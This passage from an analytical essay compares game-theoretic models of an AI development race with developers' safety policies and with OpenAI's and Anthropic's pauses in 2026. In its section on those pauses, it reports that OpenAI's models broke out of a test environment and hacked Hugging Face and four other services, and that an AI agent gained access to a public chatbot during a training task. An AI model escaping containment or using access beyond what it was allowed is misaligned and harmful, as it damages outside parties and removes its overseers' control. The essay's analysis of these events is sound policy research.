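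Role-play exercises and written scenarios also show how rivals can misunderstand each other. Players in Intelligence Rising do not know what their rivals are doing in secret, and they may think a careful leader is preparing to dominate them. In the AI Futures Project's second story, Chinese officials conclude that the United States shut Agent-4 down because it would not serve American ambitions. A mathematical model can include uncertainty about a rival's ability, but it is harder to include a rival who misreads the reason for a safety measure.

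Politics could also plausibly make an agreement fail even when the payoffs favour it. In the games and stories, elections interrupt treaties, governments are still working on last year's problem, and a company may refuse to build weapons until its government offers something in return. But each game or story includes many of these factors at once, so we cannot tell from it how much any one contributes.

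A vivid story can also seem more probable than it is. If a plot needs six developments, each with an 80% chance given those before it, the whole plot has only a 26% chance. Adding detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true. *AI 2027* has two endings, and readers may forget that the committee could split, a court could intervene, or Agent-4 could be less capable than feared.

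### Whether talk of a race encourages one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous even if no race existed. Such language can make states suspicious of one another and less willing to cooperate, and developers who believe they are in a race may cut corners on safety. They suggested describing AI as a shared project with benefits for everyone. Ó hÉigeartaigh later served on the Centre for Future Generations' panel, whose study includes a scenario called *Arms Race*.

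The objection is most serious in games where developers might otherwise cooperate, because race language does the most harm there. In a prisoner's dilemma, the language makes no difference, because a developer does better by hurrying whatever its rival does. But in the stag hunt where a developer had to be two-thirds confident in its rival before taking care, a story that lowered its confidence from 70% to 60% would be enough to make it hurry.

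One reply is that the competition is already real, and people cannot manage it without describing it. When critics of *AI 2040* raised the objection, Zvi answered in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the scenario had "roughly the right amount of talking like this is a race". Gruetzemacher and colleagues partly accept the objection. Citing the 2018 paper, they warn that powerful actors are tempted to see AI as a race and overlook the dangers they share, but they also advise decision-makers to consider Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world.

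Another reply is that a story can make racing look foolish. Neither ending of *AI 2027* is a simple victory for the country that comes first, and *AI 2040* describes the alternative to racing. But readers may not take that lesson. Vice President JD Vance alluded to *AI 2027* in an interview while discussing America's race with China, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a Croatian summary of a Guardian report.

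The facilitators of Intelligence Rising believe that players often leave with more humility and a better understanding of other countries' motives, though this is only their impression. They could test the objection by giving some groups the same rules without the word "race" or a list of victory conditions, then comparing how often teams in each version share safety research and keep their agreements.

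## How the models compare with what developers have done

In the Intelligence Rising games, no team accepted the facilitator's offer to delay its final deployment. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed real systems, although they compete for the same customers and investors. Anthropic also dropped an earlier promise to wait, fearing that less careful rivals would take the lead.

### Promises that depend on rivals

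Anthropic first published its rules for handling catastrophic risk in September 2023. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes them as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic originally wrote, as quoted by PC Gamer, that it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

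Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing that it has "a significant lead" |
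| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out close races with at least one careless competitor, where most race models predict that developers will rush. With a clear lead, Anthropic would behave like the leader in the 2013 model, and with careful competitors, it would behave like a stag hunt player who is assured that the others will cooperate. But it needs that assurance about every competitor. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of providing it, there would be only a 41% chance that all four did.

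Anthropic calls its reason a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic was therefore responding to what it expected its rivals to do, as a player in a stag hunt would.

Its claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe is stronger than what most of the models show. In Gan's main scenario, the probability of disaster falls from 75% to 57% when one laboratory almost stops its research. But Gan assumes that all laboratories take equal precautions, and a lone pause can do harm only if the developer that pauses is more careful than those that overtake it. Every developer can believe that it is the more careful one.

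*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, points to a justification for the policy change besides rivalry. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Race models mostly leave out this incentive, because the developers in them know how dangerous their systems are and decide only how much to do about it.

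People inside and outside the company disagree about how much changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author pushed for the new version, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. A commenter replies that going from an unconditional promise to a conditional one is a massive change. The commenter seems right about the wording, but the defence shows that the old promise was weak, since Anthropic could release itself from it while risking only its reputation.

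By version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. The conditional promises still apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that help to double the rate of AI progress. A model that was dangerous only because it was very good at hacking might not qualify.

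OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework, updated in April 2025. OpenAI says that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI introduced it.

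OpenAI's policy resembles the conditionally safe strategy in the repeated races, except that OpenAI promises not to lower its safeguards all the way to the rival's level. It also requires the rival to have actually released a system, whereas Anthropic can drop its delay once it believes it has lost its lead. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders approve or reject recommendations about safeguards, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

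Both policies support the modellers' assumption that developers watch their rivals when deciding how careful to be. Neither is evidence that a developer has skipped a safety test, because a company can give itself permission and never use it.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). In response, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

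OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for longer. Smaller training runs continued.

On 7 August, OpenAI had also said that it was slowing work on Astra, its next flagship model, because of the model's hacking ability. Astra had played no part in the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading laboratory committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

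OpenAI did this without a promise of restraint from its main rival, Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. The companies differed less in practice, since Anthropic also paused some of its training environments that August.

In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and it later shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, used the pause as an example in a November essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article on the Greek news site InfoCom, reports their argument that OpenAI accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories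 applied comparable standards. InfoCom also cites TechCrunch, which linked the pause to a series of security incidents. In one, an AI agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task.

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and it may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said no incident had prompted the decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he also paused the general release of new advanced models and wrote of "costly delays".

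The developers' written policies would not have helped much in predicting what they did. OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival behaved badly, yet it paused twice. Anthropic delayed its next model nine months after dropping the promise that might have required a delay.

These pauses lasted weeks, so they are weak evidence against models that predict a race. In Gan's main scenario, a month's delay leaves a laboratory almost no worse off on balance. Gan's common rule would add 51 months to the takeoff period, and no developer has delayed for anything close to that long on its own.

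The pauses are harder to reconcile with models in which the leading developer wins everything, however small its lead, such as the 2013 model with public information. In that model, a developer whose rival is six weeks behind could lose the whole prize by waiting six weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic may not believe that the race is so close to its end, or that the first developer to finish will take the whole prize.

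### What might explain the restraint

Incidents are the easiest explanation to check because they have dates. OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, and TechCrunch links the September pause to incidents too. In August, OpenAI stopped, strengthened its controls and restarted the smaller runs first, much like a firm that pauses in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

This fits Tan's model less easily, because the incident would have to make OpenAI less confident that its own system would work safely. That is plausible, since the system had attacked five outside services.

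**Liability** could matter for the same reason. A company whose models break into other companies' computers may have to compensate them, so part of the harm becomes a private risk for the developer. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, though he doubts that liability is enough by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic say they paused for security and alignment reasons, but fear of lawsuits could also have contributed, since a company would have little reason to publicize it.

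**Reputation** seems to have grown more important as the companies prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the company announced the six-week delay. That added roughly $90 billion to its value of around $1.3 trillion, so investors did not seem to regard the delay as a serious loss. But they might have been reacting to rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

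People concerned about safety also put pressure on the company. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that good practices can spread through a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says the companies then become more interested in those practices. If he is right, some precautions help a developer compete, as Miles Brundage suggested in his objection to the 2013 model.

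Amodei acknowledges that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but also speeds everyone up. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi says this is a bad trade if the "top" is still far from safe enough. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired. Amodei relies on his own recollection, and a survey of candidates who chose between the companies would be a better test.

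Scarce computing power may have made a pause cheaper for OpenAI. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use of Astra led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September. Pausing training frees computers to serve customers, although OpenAI has not given this as a reason.

Both companies cite shared danger in their public arguments, but it does not easily explain why a self-interested developer would pause alone. It better explains why both ask for rules that would also bind their rivals.

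### Attempts to slow down together

Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Siddiqui. Amodei then published an essay proposing that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. His reply did not commit OpenAI to anything, but the company also promised to admit evaluators.

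Several AI companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. Anthropic and OpenAI then published further proposals on 30 November, a few hours apart. The measures differ in what they require:

| Measure | What developers have to do | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Let outsiders observe their work | The companies themselves |
| White House accord | Police themselves | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
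| Anthropic's waiting period | Wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop its successors | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law | Assess risks, accept tests and evaluators, and obey limits on speed | The government, if legislators pass it |
| OpenAI's proposed standards | Prove that safeguards are adequate before crossing each capability threshold | Not yet decided |

Embedded evaluators are close to what Fudenberg and Koh recommend. But Zvi says the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Information that would reassure a rival can also help it catch up.

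The accord has a different weakness, which is the missing speed limit that Gan's model shows to matter.

Anthropic's waiting period illustrates the difference between what a developer will do alone and what it will accept if every developer must do the same. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one. Anthropic is trying 14 days on its own, about a fifth as long. One would expect this gap if delay is useful but puts a developer at a disadvantage when its rivals don't also wait. The shorter trial might also be a sensible way to find out how the rule works.

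OpenAI similarly argues that common standards would let companies keep improving their models without putting the more careful companies at a disadvantage. It suggests using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and other tests to decide when a company has crossed a threshold.

According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its published scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. If an inspector could not tell whether a developer had crossed the limit, no penalty, however large, would deter the developer from crossing it.

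Amodei's reasons for rejecting a complete pause suggest that a developer may feel different levels of enmity towards different rivals. He is willing to slow down alongside American competitors, but says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Most of the models give a developer a single value of *e* for all its rivals. A developer that minds losing to China much more than losing to another American company might support a common rule at home but still refuse one that left China free to continue.

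More proposals are likely to follow. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### What a proper test would need

Developers tend to announce their pauses, but a manager who drops a test to meet a deadline has reason to keep quiet. Suppose that developers face 20 decisions, pause in four and hurry in 16. If they announce every pause but outsiders learn about only one in eight of the other decisions, the public record will contain four pauses and two cases of haste. Developers will appear to have been careful in two-thirds of their decisions, when they were careful in only 20%. The public record can also make developers look less careful than they were, because journalists rarely report on a test that a company finished on schedule.

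Companies are also selective about the reasons they give. OpenAI described its September pause while arguing for standards that would bind its competitors, so it had a reason to stress what it lost by pausing. Anthropic had just listed its shares and was facing protests when it called its delay proactive. Both accounts may be accurate but incomplete, since neither company had to mention every motive.

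There are also only three cases, OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay, and two of them have been linked to incidents. Even if the three were a random sample of all pauses, the share of pauses that follow incidents could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

A researcher could do much better with records that developers probably already have:

- a dated list of the safety tests planned for each training run and release, with a note of which ones staff finished, shortened or cancelled;
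- the recommendations of safety staff and the decisions of the leaders who accepted or overruled them;
- what managers believed at the time about how close their rivals were;
- all incidents and near misses, including those that did not lead to a pause;
- the share of staff and computing power devoted to safety each month.

Some of this information already reaches people outside a project's management. Anthropic publishes a report on its risks every three to six months, shows the full version to at least 200 employees and tells its board each quarter about reported breaches of the policy. Evaluators inside several companies could collect the same records in the same form and release them after a delay, when they would be less useful to competitors.

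Researchers could compare how much testing a company did before and after a rival released an unexpectedly strong model. If companies cut tests most when the race was close, that would support the 2013 model with public information. If those far behind cut the most, they would resemble the desperate followers in Stafford and colleagues' model. If a company did more testing after learning that its rival had been careful, the race would look more like a stag hunt.
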